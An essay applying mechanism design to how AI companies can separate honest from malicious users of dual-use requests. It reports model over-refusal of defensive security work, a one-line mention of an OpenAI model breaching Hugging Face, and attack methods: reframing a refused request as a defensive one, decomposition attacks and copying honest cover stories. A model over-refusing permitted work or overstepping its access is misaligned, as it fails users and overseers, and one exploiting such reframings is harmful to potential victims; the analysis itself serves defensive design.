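# Mechanism design for revealing the intent of AI users

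## The same request from honest and malicious users

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for people who each know something the rule-maker does not. An auctioneer cannot see what a painting is worth to each bidder, but a good auction gets bidders to show it through their bids. Companies that run AI systems face a similar problem. Suppose two people ask a chatbot, "What techniques do online investment scams commonly use?" One is a man whose mother has begun moving her savings to a trading platform nobody has heard of. The other plans to run such a scam. A good answer serves both, and the company cannot tell from the question which of them sent it. Mechanism design here means choosing which answers to offer, and on what conditions, so that honest and malicious users act differently.

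A dual-use request is one whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Both kinds of sender are common. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), which describes fraud networks that the company banned from ChatGPT, reports that people use the chatbot to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others use it for scams. Most of the scammers wanted translations, messages and social media posts, so their wording probably often differed from that of people trying to avoid scams. Identical requests are the hardest part of this wider overlap to deal with. In computer security, a question about exploiting a heap overflow, a common kind of memory bug, may come from a researcher or from a state-backed hacking group, as the security firm Irregular points out in *Navigating Dual-Use*.

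A requester's intent is the use they plan to make of the answer. Intent differs from identity, since checking documents can establish that someone asking about malware works for a bank, but that employee may still plan to steal from it. Intent also differs from later use, since a would-be fraudster can abandon the plan and an honest reader can later find a harmful use for the answer. Identity and later use leave records that a company or a court can examine, but intent usually leaves none by the time the company has to answer. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) counts something as misuse only if a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, so accidents fall outside the definition. It covers the plan and the act together, but a chatbot has to respond before the act.

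### Two errors and the trade-off between them

A company that cannot see users' intent will sometimes refuse honest people and sometimes help malicious ones. Irregular argues that every refusal policy makes both mistakes to some extent. OpenAI found in its investigation, for example, that its models had helped a malicious operation, probably based in Cambodia, write detailed biographies of fake investment experts and then social media messages in their voices.

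Wrongful refusals are easier to count, because a researcher can collect requests from people whose purpose nobody doubts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 requests that student teams typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three language models refused 12.2% of the requests, with vague and generic replies counted as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. It reached 43.8% for requests about hardening a system against attack, a clearly defensive task. The models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. Because all the requests came from defenders, the study also cannot show how often the same models would have helped an attacker.

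Security teams still make this complaint about newer models. In July 2026, an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The platform's own responders could not use frontier models during the incident, according to an architect at the security company Illumio quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*. That is one vendor's remark, but Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, makes the same complaint on behalf of security teams in general. The harm can also be emotional. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that people seeking mental-health support felt frustrated, insulted and surveilled when a chatbot took their intent to be risky.

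Anderljung and Hazell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, stated the problem in general terms in 2023. They argue that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of AI also hinder good ones, and they call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It arises because a restriction on what a system will do takes effect well before any harm, when whoever imposes it knows least. The police can look at what a person did with an answer, but the company sees only a question about the most effective ways to hack a network, which an intruder or a security professional might ask. A shorter companion piece, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, gives the example of a ban on any text about violence, which would block harmful material but also stop people from writing or analysing a good deal of fiction.

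"Nearly all" is the two authors' judgement, based on examples rather than measurement. It seems right to us for any rule that acts on the words of a request, because defenders have to use attackers' vocabulary, as the cyber-defence contest illustrates. The authors still think restrictions are warranted where the potential harm is high, where measures later in the chain do not suffice, and where someone can find a way to aim the restriction at misuse. Mechanism design may offer such a way.

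### Types, menus and choices

In mechanism design, a person's type is the private fact that distinguishes them from other participants. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which applies mechanism design to regulators and AI companies, uses "type" for whatever an agent knows and the designer does not. The simplest way to divide chatbot users is into two types, honest and malicious. Many real users fall somewhere between the two, and the same person may be honest about one request and malicious about the next.

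Screening means offering options from which people of different types will choose differently. Insurers do this when they sell a cheap policy with a high excess alongside an expensive policy with a low one, since drivers who expect few accidents tend to choose the cheap policy. The designer can infer a person's type from their choice if the types choose differently (they separate), but not if they choose alike (they pool). In screening, the designer moves first by setting the menu, but in other models the user moves first. Bimaj, in a thesis at the University of Padua, models a medical chatbot and its users as a signalling game, in which the user sends a message and the chatbot must respond without knowing the user's type.

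A scheme is incentive-compatible when each type of user best serves its own goals by choosing the option meant for it. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) gives the textbook definition, in which every participant gets the best outcome by reporting his or her true preferences. The revelation principle, a result from the 1970s, closely links the two definitions. If a designer can reach an outcome with some set of rules, she can also reach it by asking people their type and attaching consequences to their answers that make honesty their best choice. A chatbot that asks "Are you malicious?" and gives the same full help to everyone who says no gives malicious users no reason to answer truthfully.

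### A worked example

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message. Since the model cannot tell them apart, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". On this view, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use them to cause harm, while others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions.

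The same device, with invented numbers, shows how much separating honest users from malicious ones could be worth. Of 1,000 requesters, 990 are honest and 10 are malicious. The company can give a full answer, give a bounded answer that leaves out the details most useful for harm, or refuse. For the question about scams, a bounded answer might include the warning signs but not the scripts that work. The totals below are the gains to honest users minus the harm that malicious users do to others. They exclude what malicious users gain for themselves, though those gains will determine what malicious users choose.

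| Policy | Value to each honest user | Value to each malicious user | Harm by each malicious user | Total for 1,000 requesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer for all | 10 | 40 | 2,000 | −10,100 |
| Bounded answer for all | 7 | 2 | 50 | 6,430 |
| Refusal for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full for the honest, bounded for the malicious | 10 | 2 | 50 | 9,400 |

Giving everyone full answers provides honest users with 9,900 in benefit but lets malicious users do 20,000 in harm. Bounded answers provide 6,930 in benefit and allow 500 in harm, which makes them the best policy that treats everyone alike. In June 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reported criticism of Anthropic's Fable 5 for a similar policy of declining all cyber-related queries and redirecting users to less capable models.

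If the bounded answer stays open to everyone, perfect separation would raise the total from 6,430 to 9,400, so separation is worth at most 2,970, or 3 per honest user. All of that gain comes from honest users receiving an answer worth 10 to them instead of 7. Malicious users get the bounded answer either way, so harm does not fall. Any time, money or privacy that honest users lose under a scheme must be subtracted from those 3 units.

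Separation is worse than giving everyone the bounded answer if even two of the ten malicious users obtain the full answer. Each one who does adds 1,950 of harm, as much as 650 honest users gain from separation, so a gain of 1,020 remains if only one gets through. The company also cannot offer both answers for free and let users choose, because the full answer is worth 40 to a malicious user and the bounded answer only 2, so malicious users would pick the full answer too.

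Two of the invented numbers are questionable. Setting the harm after a refusal at 0 assumes that malicious users can't get the answer elsewhere, such as from an openly released model. If they can, restricting the answer prevents less harm than the table implies. The value of 7 for a bounded answer is also a guess, although there is some evidence that honest users would prefer one to a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants rate replies to queries with an assigned motive, benign or malicious. General information without actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the participants were playing a part, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether the replies would have met a real user's needs. The replies also concealed that anything was missing, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to be open about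 holding back, and users may like a bounded answer less when they know it is one.

### How far an observation should move the odds

A company might try to work out each requester's type from what it can already observe. Bayes' rule states how far an observation should change its opinion, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of malice after the observation = prior odds × likelihood ratio

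The prior odds are the odds before the observation, here 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the requester is malicious, divided by its probability if the requester is honest. If a phrase appears in half of malicious requests and a tenth of honest ones, the ratio is 5 and the odds rise to 5 to 99, so about one in 21 of the people who use the phrase is malicious. If the phrase is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99, however sinister or reassuring the phrase sounds. The ratio tends towards 1 for anything that malicious users can easily copy.

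An observation can also be informative and still be of no practical use. In the example, moving from bounded to full answers gains 3 for each honest user and costs 1,950 for each malicious one, so it pays only when there are more than 650 honest users to every malicious one. The population starts at 99. Evidence of good intent would have to cut the odds of malice by a factor of about 6.6 before a full answer became the better choice. In the other direction, refusal beats a bounded answer only when there is more than one malicious user to about seven honest ones, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 14. (The starting odds matter a great deal here. If they stood at 1 to 3, the most favourable figure in OpenAI's estimate for scam-related use as a whole, these same payoffs would favour refusing everyone.)

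Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. Suppose a detector of malicious requests worked equally well. It would flag two or three of the 10 malicious users and 89 of the 990 honest ones. The odds that a user is malicious would then be about 1 to 34 among flagged users and 1 to 122 among the rest. The bounded answer is best at both odds, so the company would have no reason to treat flagged users differently, even though they are more likely to be malicious.

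Anderljung and Hazell's formula for judging a restriction has the same structure as Bayes' rule, with the stakes added. It multiplies a Value Ratio by a Targetedness Ratio. The Value Ratio is the number of misuses over the number of uses, times the average harm of a misuse over the average value of a use. In the example it is (10 ÷ 990) × (2,000 ÷ 10), or about 2, so unrestricted answers do about twice as much harm as good. The Targetedness Ratio is the rate of true positives over the rate of false positives, times the restriction's average effect on the misuses it touches over its average effect on the uses. The first part, true positives over false positives, is the likelihood ratio of being caught by the restriction. (The paper also defines the Targetedness Ratio in words, but that definition is inverted. The equation fits the argument.)

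Giving everyone bounded answers affects all users alike, so that part of the formula equals 1. The policy cuts the harm of a misuse by 97.5% and the value of a use by 30%, a ratio of 3.25. The whole product is about 6.6, which means the policy prevents about 6.6 units of harm for each unit of value that honest users lose. It does this purely through what the answer leaves out, without distinguishing between users.

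## Why a copied explanation reveals nothing

The simplest way to learn why someone wants an answer is to ask, and many users volunteer a reason, but that reason may be false. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy, and asked for strategies. It refused. They then wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them, and asked which strategies to expect. This time the model gave them a list, including public corrections of small mistakes. Anyone who wants to make a coworker unhappy can get the list by sending the second message. This is one exchange with one model, so it doesn't show how often such a change of story works, but it raises the question of when a company should believe what users write about themselves.

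### When a claim carries information

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the speaker the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be credible. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs but does not know her ability. In their first case, an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and find the other boring, while a less able Sally would find the demanding job stressful and the other manageable. The company also wants her in the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. In their second case, the demanding job pays better, and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim to be able whether or not she was, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

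Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the two sides' interests partly agree. In their model, one person knows a number and the other acts on what she says about it. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, she effectively reports only which of several ranges the number lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem survived and they supplied a correct proof.)

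Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and she wants the company to think she is 10 points better than she is. An exact figure would not be credible, because she would add to it. But she can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30". The company's best guess is 15 after the first statement and 65 after the second. If her ability is 20, she wants the company to guess 30. Lying would raise the guess to 65, which is further from 30 than 15 is, so she truthfully says "below 30". If her ability is 40, she wants a guess of 50, which is closer to 65 than to 15, so she truthfully says "above 30". If she wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even rough statements like these would not be credible.

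Some of what users tell a chatbot is like Sally's first case. Someone who says she is a beginner usually wants an answer for beginners, and the company wants to give her one. The purpose a user gives for asking about investment scams is more like the second case. Honest and malicious users in this example both prefer the full answer to the bounded one, so both will say whatever gets it.

Talk fails in this way whenever every type of speaker wants the same response, even if the speaker and the listener are not complete enemies. Talk is also useless when one side's gain is always the other's loss. In that case, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as "babbling", in which the speaker's words have no connection with the truth.

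Unlike a copied explanation, a confession reveals something about the user's intent, which is why the first message about the coworker was informative. Farrell and Rabin observe that people judge a statement partly by asking why the speaker would want them to believe it. Honest users gain nothing by claiming a bad purpose, so a company has good reason to believe someone who admits to one. But a malicious user who thinks ahead won't confess, so refusing users who admit a bad purpose mainly stops people who haven't considered how the system will respond.

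### From a copied claim to a copied request

The same reasoning applies to anything a malicious user can easily copy, including the wording of a request and a history of harmless chats. A policy is a rule that assigns an answer, or a set of probabilities over several answers, to each input the system receives. Suppose an honest user asks about scams, explains that he is worried about his mother, and has a long history of questions about gardening. If a malicious user can reproduce the question, the explanation and the history, the policy must assign her the same answer or probabilities, because the system receives the same input from both users.

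This holds for any policy. If honest users receive different answers depending on what they write, a malicious user can copy the request that gets the answer she likes best. Reading requests more accurately changes which ones receive full answers, but it cannot prevent her from sending one of those.

Malicious users also have a reason to vary their explanations. If they all used the same one, it would become suspicious, and the company could start giving bounded answers to people who used it. In the limit, their messages look like a random sample of honest ones, and every likelihood ratio is 1.

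Some attackers don't need to give an explanation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a plainly harmful question into several mundane ones. For example, someone who wants to modify a virus so that the immune system misses it might ask about viral surface proteins, which a biologist could ask about for ordinary reasons. The paper argues that whether to answer depends on who is asking and why, so a company needs evidence about the real world that users cannot easily manipulate. Making a model harder to trick with clever prompts does not supply that evidence.

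### The least that malicious users can gain

A company that has to treat honest and malicious users alike can still choose answers, or randomize between them, so that honest users get a lot of help and malicious users get little. For each average value q that an honest user could get, some mixture of answers provides it while giving malicious users as little as possible.

For q = 7, the company can give everyone the bounded answer, which is worth 2 to a malicious user. It could also reach 7 by giving the full answer 70% of the time and refusing otherwise, but then a malicious user would get 28 on average. For q = 8.5, its best option is to give the bounded answer half the time and the full answer half the time. Honest users then average (7 + 10) ÷ 2 = 8.5 and malicious users average (2 + 40) ÷ 2 = 21. The table uses the same population as before, 990 honest requesters and 10 malicious ones.

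| Value to each honest user (q) | Mixture that helps malicious users least | Value to each malicious user | Harm by each malicious user | Total for 1,000 requesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | Half refusal, half bounded | 1 | 25 | 3,215 |
| 7 | Bounded | 2 | 50 | 6,430 |
| 8.5 | Half bounded, half full | 21 | 1,025 | −1,835 |
| 10 | Full | 40 | 2,000 | −10,100 |

If a policy relies on copyable evidence and gives honest users q, a malicious user who copies well gets at least the figure in the third column. That minimum rises by 2/7 for each unit of honest value up to 7, and by about 12.7 per unit after that, because the company can then improve on the bounded answer only by sometimes giving the full one.

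Randomising doesn't help the company here. Starting from bounded answers for everyone, the total falls by about 165 for each percentage point of requests that get the full answer instead. The table also makes random policies look better than they are, because it assumes that each person asks only once. If the system chooses independently for each request and gives the full answer half the time, someone who asks three times has an 88% chance of getting it at least once.

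There is a simpler bound that does not require working out the best mixture. Suppose that every useful answer gives a malicious user at least ρ units of value for each unit it gives an honest user. For every answer, then,

value to a malicious user ≥ ρ × value to an honest user

Refusal satisfies this too, since both sides are 0. Averaging both sides over any mixture of answers gives

average value to a malicious user ≥ ρq

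In the example, the bounded answer has a ratio of 2/7 and the full answer 4, so ρ = 2/7. The bound is exact at q = 7, where it gives 2. At q = 10 it gives about 2.9, although the true floor is 40. The bound shows that some help to malicious users is unavoidable, but the actual minimum may be much higher.

Deliberately wrong answers could leave a malicious user below the floor that a refusal sets, but a company that cannot tell its users apart would also mislead the honest ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that plausible but misleading replies often hindered novices more than refusals did, because they sent people down dead ends. The man worried about his mother's savings would likewise be better off with no answer than with false warning signs.

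### Useful capability, reliable safety and open access

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the argument in general form in *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*. Their model separates the capability an answer releases from the evidence about how the recipient will use it. The safeguard has to act before that use, and an attacker can imitate both a benign request and the history behind it. Under these conditions, they derive the exact worst-case lower bound on how much the system helps attackers if it keeps giving useful answers. They conclude that a system cannot combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access.

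In the running example, a company gives up some useful capability if it offers only bounded answers, and reliable safety if it offers full answers to everyone. If it offers full answers only to people who can prove something about themselves, it gives up open access.

How serious this trilemma is depends on the standards for usefulness and reliability. If the company is content with a value of 7 for honest users and can tolerate 50 of harm from each malicious one, it can make the bounded answer available to everyone and have all three. It cannot have all three if it insists on 8.5 or can tolerate no harm. We therefore read the result as applying to demanding standards. It does not imply that text-based safeguards are worthless, and Wu and colleagues propose adding to existing safeguards.

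They propose adding a trusted credential, meaning evidence that is hard to copy and that predicts what the person will do with the answer. They distinguish between a credential that improves a safeguard and one that meets the stronger condition needed to eliminate the floor.

In the example, suppose every honest user holds a credential, and the company gives full answers to holders and refuses everyone else. If one in ten malicious users also holds the credential, malicious users average 4 instead of 40. That is a large improvement, but each malicious holder still receives the full answer. In this setting, the floor reaches 0 only if no malicious user can obtain the credential. An identity check alone is unlikely to meet that condition because it does not establish intent.

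Wu and colleagues cite evaluations of dual-use requests, attacks that adapt to a safeguard and existing trusted-access programmes as evidence that their conditions matter in practice. This evidence can show that some attackers copy honest users, but not that all of them do. The worst-case floor applies in full only to attackers who copy well.

### Useful answers that do no harm

The floor would be 0 if some answer were useful enough to honest people and worthless to malicious ones. Mattsson and colleagues study whether such answers exist. In their main model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, guards choose which buildings to protect and a burglar chooses which to enter. Either side may be unable to work out its best strategy alone. An AI can work it out, but it does not know who is asking, so both sides can get any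 advice it gives.

The paper proves that if the advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy, it always lets the attacker compute his. Finding either strategy from scratch can be hard, but anyone who knows the defender's can find the attacker's by solving linear equations. The proof covers almost all games of this kind and assumes the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender.

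This theorem is about the best possible help, so it leaves open what answers that give less help can achieve. A second model in the same paper shows that this varies from case to case. In one game, two players search for a treasure hidden in one of two places, and they split it if both choose correctly. The defender's expected share would rise from a half to three quarters if only she were told where it is. If both players are told, each still expects a half, and no public advice does better.

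Another game has four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender win whatever the attacker does, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. Each side wins half the time whether the AI reveals everything or nothing. But the defender wins three quarters of the time if the AI reveals the situation only when that favours her.

The second game is encouraging for bounded answers. Advice to call the bank on its published number before sending money helps a potential victim but is of little use to a fraudster. When Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude for an answer about the coworker that would help only a sincere person, it replied that this was impossible but that it could get close. It suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague, among other things. Mattsson and colleagues ask whether such safe advice is less helpful, and for many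 requests it probably is. If the bounded answer in the running example were completely harmless, the floor would fall from 2 to 0 at q = 7 and from 21 to 20 at q = 8.5, but stay at 40 at q = 10. Harmless answers can safely provide modest help, but not the dangerous details that some people need for a good reason.

### Careless attackers and the cost of copying

A more practical objection is that many malicious users are careless or unskilled. They confess, use criminal slang or ask for a finished phishing message, and a system that reads the text may catch them. The example can show how many the system would have to catch, but measuring how many it actually catches requires data.

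Suppose the company gives full answers to everyone whose request looks innocent and bounded answers to the rest, and never flags an honest user by mistake. This is better than giving everyone bounded answers only if the system catches at least nine of the ten malicious users. If the full answer led to harm of 500 instead of 2,000, catching four would be enough. Imperfect copying is therefore a good reason to rely on text where misuse does moderate damage, but not for tasks that Anthropic's constitution would have Claude decline even if only one sender in a million could misuse them, because that sender may copy well.

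Malicious users' lack of skill may also offer less protection than it seems to. One capable person can write a convincing cover story and share it with many others, who only have to paste it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that safeguards did not meaningfully impede novices working on dual-use biology problems, which suggests that people can get such help without expertise in biology. The finding is weaker evidence about whether someone with a harmful plan would disguise it well.

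Some people also dislike lying. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, and they cite a bargaining experiment in which participants did better than theory allows for people who lie whenever it benefits them. Economists can model this reluctance as a cost of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and claims that nobody can fake at the other. A small cost changes little, however, because Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, finds that his model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk as this cost shrinks. People planning a fraud are also unlikely to be the most reluctant to lie.

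Mattsson and colleagues reach a similar condition for longer conversations. A chatbot could ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easy to answer, but an attacker could invent a victim's experiences, or behave well for several rounds to get valuable advice later. She has a reason to keep pretending as long as she gains more from the advice than she loses by pretending. In the running example, a malicious user who passes for honest gains 38 by getting the full answer instead of the bounded one, so she would give up copying only if she lost more than 38 by doing it.

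## How a choice can separate users

A malicious user gains 38 from a false explanation, far more than she loses by giving it. Economists have worked out what people reveal when they have to do something more burdensome than talk, such as study for a degree, accept a worse insurance policy or wait in a queue.

### Education as a signal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants will be. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the others are worth 2. They can choose any amount of education before they apply. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but each unit costs the less productive applicants 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones 0.5.

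Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 on education to earn 2, leaving him 0.5, so he does better to skip it and earn 1. A more productive applicant spends only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so she studies. The employer then finds that everyone with the education is worth 2 and everyone without it is worth 1, which matches what they are paid. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units separates the groups this way. With a lower threshold both groups would study, and with a higher one neither would.

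The separation depends entirely on the difference in cost. Spence points out that if education cost everyone the same, all applicants would respond to the pay scale in the same way and the employer would learn nothing from their choices. He counts time and mental strain as costs, so a signal need not involve money.

Separation can also do more harm than good. If the threshold rises from 1.2 to 1.8 units, the employer learns nothing new, but each productive applicant loses another 0.3. Both groups may also be worse off than they would be without signalling. If nine in ten applicants are productive, an employer who couldn't tell them apart would pay everyone 1.9. With the threshold at 1.5, productive applicants are left with 1.25 and the others with 1. A scheme that separates chatbot users can fail in the same way if the burden on honest users outweighs what they gain over the bounded answer.

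The employer in Spence's model eventually learns how productive its employees are, and it revises its pay scale if graduates turn out to be no better than anyone else. Spence defines an equilibrium as a set of beliefs that this experience keeps confirming. AI companies often lack this feedback. A company that answers a question about investment scams rarely finds out what the user did next, so it could keep a useless test for years.

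### Insurance policies that sort their buyers

In Spence's example, applicants choose how much to study, and the employer interprets that choice. An insurer can instead design the options that customers choose from. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied markets in which customers know their own chance of an accident but insurers do not.

Suppose an accident costs £1,000, and careful drivers have a 10% chance of one while careless drivers have a 30% chance. Full cover breaks even at £100 for a careful driver and £300 for a careless one. If an insurer offered full cover at both prices, everyone would buy the £100 policy and the insurer would lose money. So it offers full cover at the higher rate and only partial cover at the lower one. Careless drivers choose full cover if the partial policy leaves enough of the loss uninsured. Careful drivers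 accept partial cover because they seldom have accidents.

The cheap policy therefore has to be unattractive to careless drivers, so the careful drivers it is meant for go without full cover. Careless drivers get what they would get if there were no careful drivers. Rothschild and Stiglitz remark that everyone could be made better off if high-risk customers admitted to being high-risk. Honest chatbot users are in the same position as careful drivers, because they bear whatever burden is needed to keep malicious users from choosing the same option.

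Competition can undo the arrangement. If there are few careless drivers, a rival insurer can offer everyone more cover at an average price, and careful drivers would rather subsidise a few bad risks than go without the extra cover. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that this average-price policy cannot last either, because another insurer can then attract the careful drivers away, so the market may have no equilibrium.

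This seems relevant to AI companies because they compete with one another and, in the running example, only one user in a hundred is malicious. A rival could win honest users by giving full answers with no conditions. An AI company has less reason than an insurer to avoid doing this, because an insurer pays for the accidents of the careless drivers it takes on, whereas most of the harm from a scam falls on its victims.

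### Burdens and the people who will bear them

*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) applies similar reasoning to public benefits. A burden is time, effort or delay that a person must bear to get something and that nobody receives as payment. In the paper's example, two people are entitled to a benefit, but one would gain 100 units of well-being from it and the other only 10. A burden that reduces each person's well-being by 11, such as a long wait, deters the person who would gain 10 but not the one who would gain 100. The agency does not need to know beforehand who would gain more.

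Time spent waiting is still a pure loss. *Strategic Sorting* (Zeckhauser, 2019) describes burdens in health care as a way to steer scarce treatment towards people who benefit more from it, without quotas or prices, on the presumption that these people are more willing to bear the burdens. The argument relies heavily on that presumption, which treats willingness to wait as a measure of how strong a claim someone has to treatment.

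Each person's choice depends on how the burden compares with the gain. In the benefits example, people face the same burden but gain different amounts, while in Spence's example they gain the same amount (a rise from 1 to 2) but face different burdens.

### A free bounded answer and a full answer with a burden

Suppose an AI company gives the bounded answer to anyone who asks and attaches a burden to the full answer. The full answer is worth 3 more than the bounded one to an honest user, and 38 more to a malicious user. This menu separates them under two conditions:

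burden on an honest user ≤ 3

burden on a malicious user ≥ 38

If the burden on honest users is above 3, they settle for the bounded answer. If the burden on malicious users is below 38, they take the full one. (At exactly 3 or 38 a user is indifferent, and the conditions assume that she then picks the option meant for her.)

If everyone who takes the full answer bears the same burden, no level of burden meets both conditions. The table shows what happens in this case. The totals are calculated as before, with the burden subtracted from honest users' gains.

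| Burden on each user who takes the full answer | Honest users choose | Malicious users choose | Total for 1,000 requesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full | Full | −10,100 |
| 2 | Full | Full | −12,080 |
| 10 | Bounded | Full | −13,070 |
| 40 | Bounded | Bounded | 6,430 |

A burden of 10 gives the worst total in the table. It separates the two groups in the wrong direction, since only malicious users now get the full answer. A burden of 40 brings the total back to 6,430, the same as if the company didn't offer the full answer at all. A fee would lead to the same choices, but someone would receive the money.

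When a burden is the same for everyone, the people who want the answer most are the most likely to accept it. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, those are the people the benefit helps most, but the person who most wants a working scam script may well be planning to run the scam. Whether this holds for real users depends on the population, and a later section covers field studies of whom burdens deter.

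Equal burdens look better against misuse that needs volume. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes proof of work, in which a computer must solve a puzzle before a service accepts its request. The puzzle takes a lot of computation to solve but little to check. Someone who sends one email hardly notices the burden, but a spammer who sends a million, each worth a fraction of a penny to him, may find that the puzzles cost more than the campaign earns. The burden deters the spammer rather than the honest sender because the honest sender gains more per message. A company might use such puzzles against someone who wants thousands of personalised scam messages, but they would not help much where a single answer is enough to do the harm.

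### A burden that costs malicious users more

Suppose the company finds a task that reduces an honest user's gain by 1 and a malicious user's by 60. An honest user who completes it has a net gain of 9, more than the 7 from the bounded answer. A malicious user would have a net loss of 20, so she takes the bounded answer and gains 2. The total is 990 × 9 − 10 × 50 = 8,410. That is 1,980 more than the company achieves by giving everyone the bounded answer, and 990 less than it would achieve if it could separate users without reducing their gains.

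If one malicious user finds the task as easy as honest users do, the total falls to 6,460, only 30 more than the total from giving everyone the bounded answer. If two do, the scheme is clearly worse than having no scheme.

Such a task has to be easy for honest users because of something that comes with honest use, such as control of a server. Suppose a woman asks for help finding weaknesses in a web server. The AI company sends her a random string and asks her to publish it at a particular address on that server. This takes a few minutes if she runs the server, but if she plans to attack it, she first has to break in, which is what she wanted help with. Organisations that issue security certificates for websites already run checks of this kind.

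Control of a system is still only a rough guide to intent. A consultant may have permission to test a server but be unable to publish on it, so she has to ask her client, and the task may cost her more than 1. An intruder who is already inside can publish the string and then ask for help getting further. An attacker can also install the same software on her own machine, prove that she controls it, and use what she learns against other people's machines.

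The company could address the last problem by tying its help to the server in question. For instance, it could run the tests itself and report the results without explaining a method that works on any server. Spence noted that a characteristic may be informative for some kinds of job and useless for others. Similarly, proof of control is informative for some requests but not for the question about investment scams, because the man worried about his mother controls no computer system that a fraudster would have to break into.

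Tests of ability are a tempting substitute for tests of intent. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) models AI agents that advertise their skills to other agents, and argues that reliable and unreliable agents separate once faking a skill costs more than it gains. In a simulation where reliable agents succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%, false advertising drops from a majority of agents to almost none as the cost of faking passes the gain. Mittal notes that the simulation illustrates the theory and does not estimate how large the effects would be in practice.

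The condition is the same as for malicious users above, but the source of the burden is different. An unreliable agent struggles with a test question because it lacks the skill. A malicious programmer may be just as skilled as an honest one, so an exam for chatbot users would mostly turn away beginners.

### Spreading the cost, buying access and going elsewhere

The burden of 60 deters a malicious user who wants one full answer. If completing the task once entitles her to two, they are worth 76 more to her than two bounded answers, so she comes out 16 ahead. For n full answers, a burden that users bear once must be at least 38n for malicious users, and honest users will accept up to 3n. A burden of 60 is therefore too small for any n above 1. The company could ask for a new proof before each answer, but honest users would then bear a burden of 1 each time.

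Xu and Li consider this choice for websites that want to admit AI agents but keep out simple scripts. They propose questions that a language model can answer and a script mostly cannot. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), while two scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. But a client can use a language model to pass the check and then run a script, which spreads the tokens used for one answer over everything the script does afterwards. Xu and Li conclude that a website has to choose jointly how often to check and how much each check permits, since frequent checks get in the way of legitimate agents.

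They also note that people who face CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from bots, can pay others to solve them. Any burden has this weakness, because users can take the cheapest way past it. Someone who can complete the task for 1 could sell access for 20 and make 19. A buyer who values access at 38 would then pay 20 instead of 60. Tying the answer to one server helps here too, since a buyer has little use for a report on somebody else's machine.

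Both groups' choices depend on their outside option, meaning what they can get elsewhere. If another company offers honest users a free answer worth 9.5, they will go there, because the full answer with its burden is worth only 9. If malicious users can get an answer worth 39 to them from an openly released model, even a burden of 2 that is the same for both groups would keep them away, since 40 − 2 is less than 39. Honest users would still accept that burden if they had nowhere better to go. The company's records would then show perfect separation, although malicious users were doing nearly as much harm as before with the other model. A fall in the number of suspicious users is therefore weak evidence that a scheme has prevented harm.

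### Patient imitation

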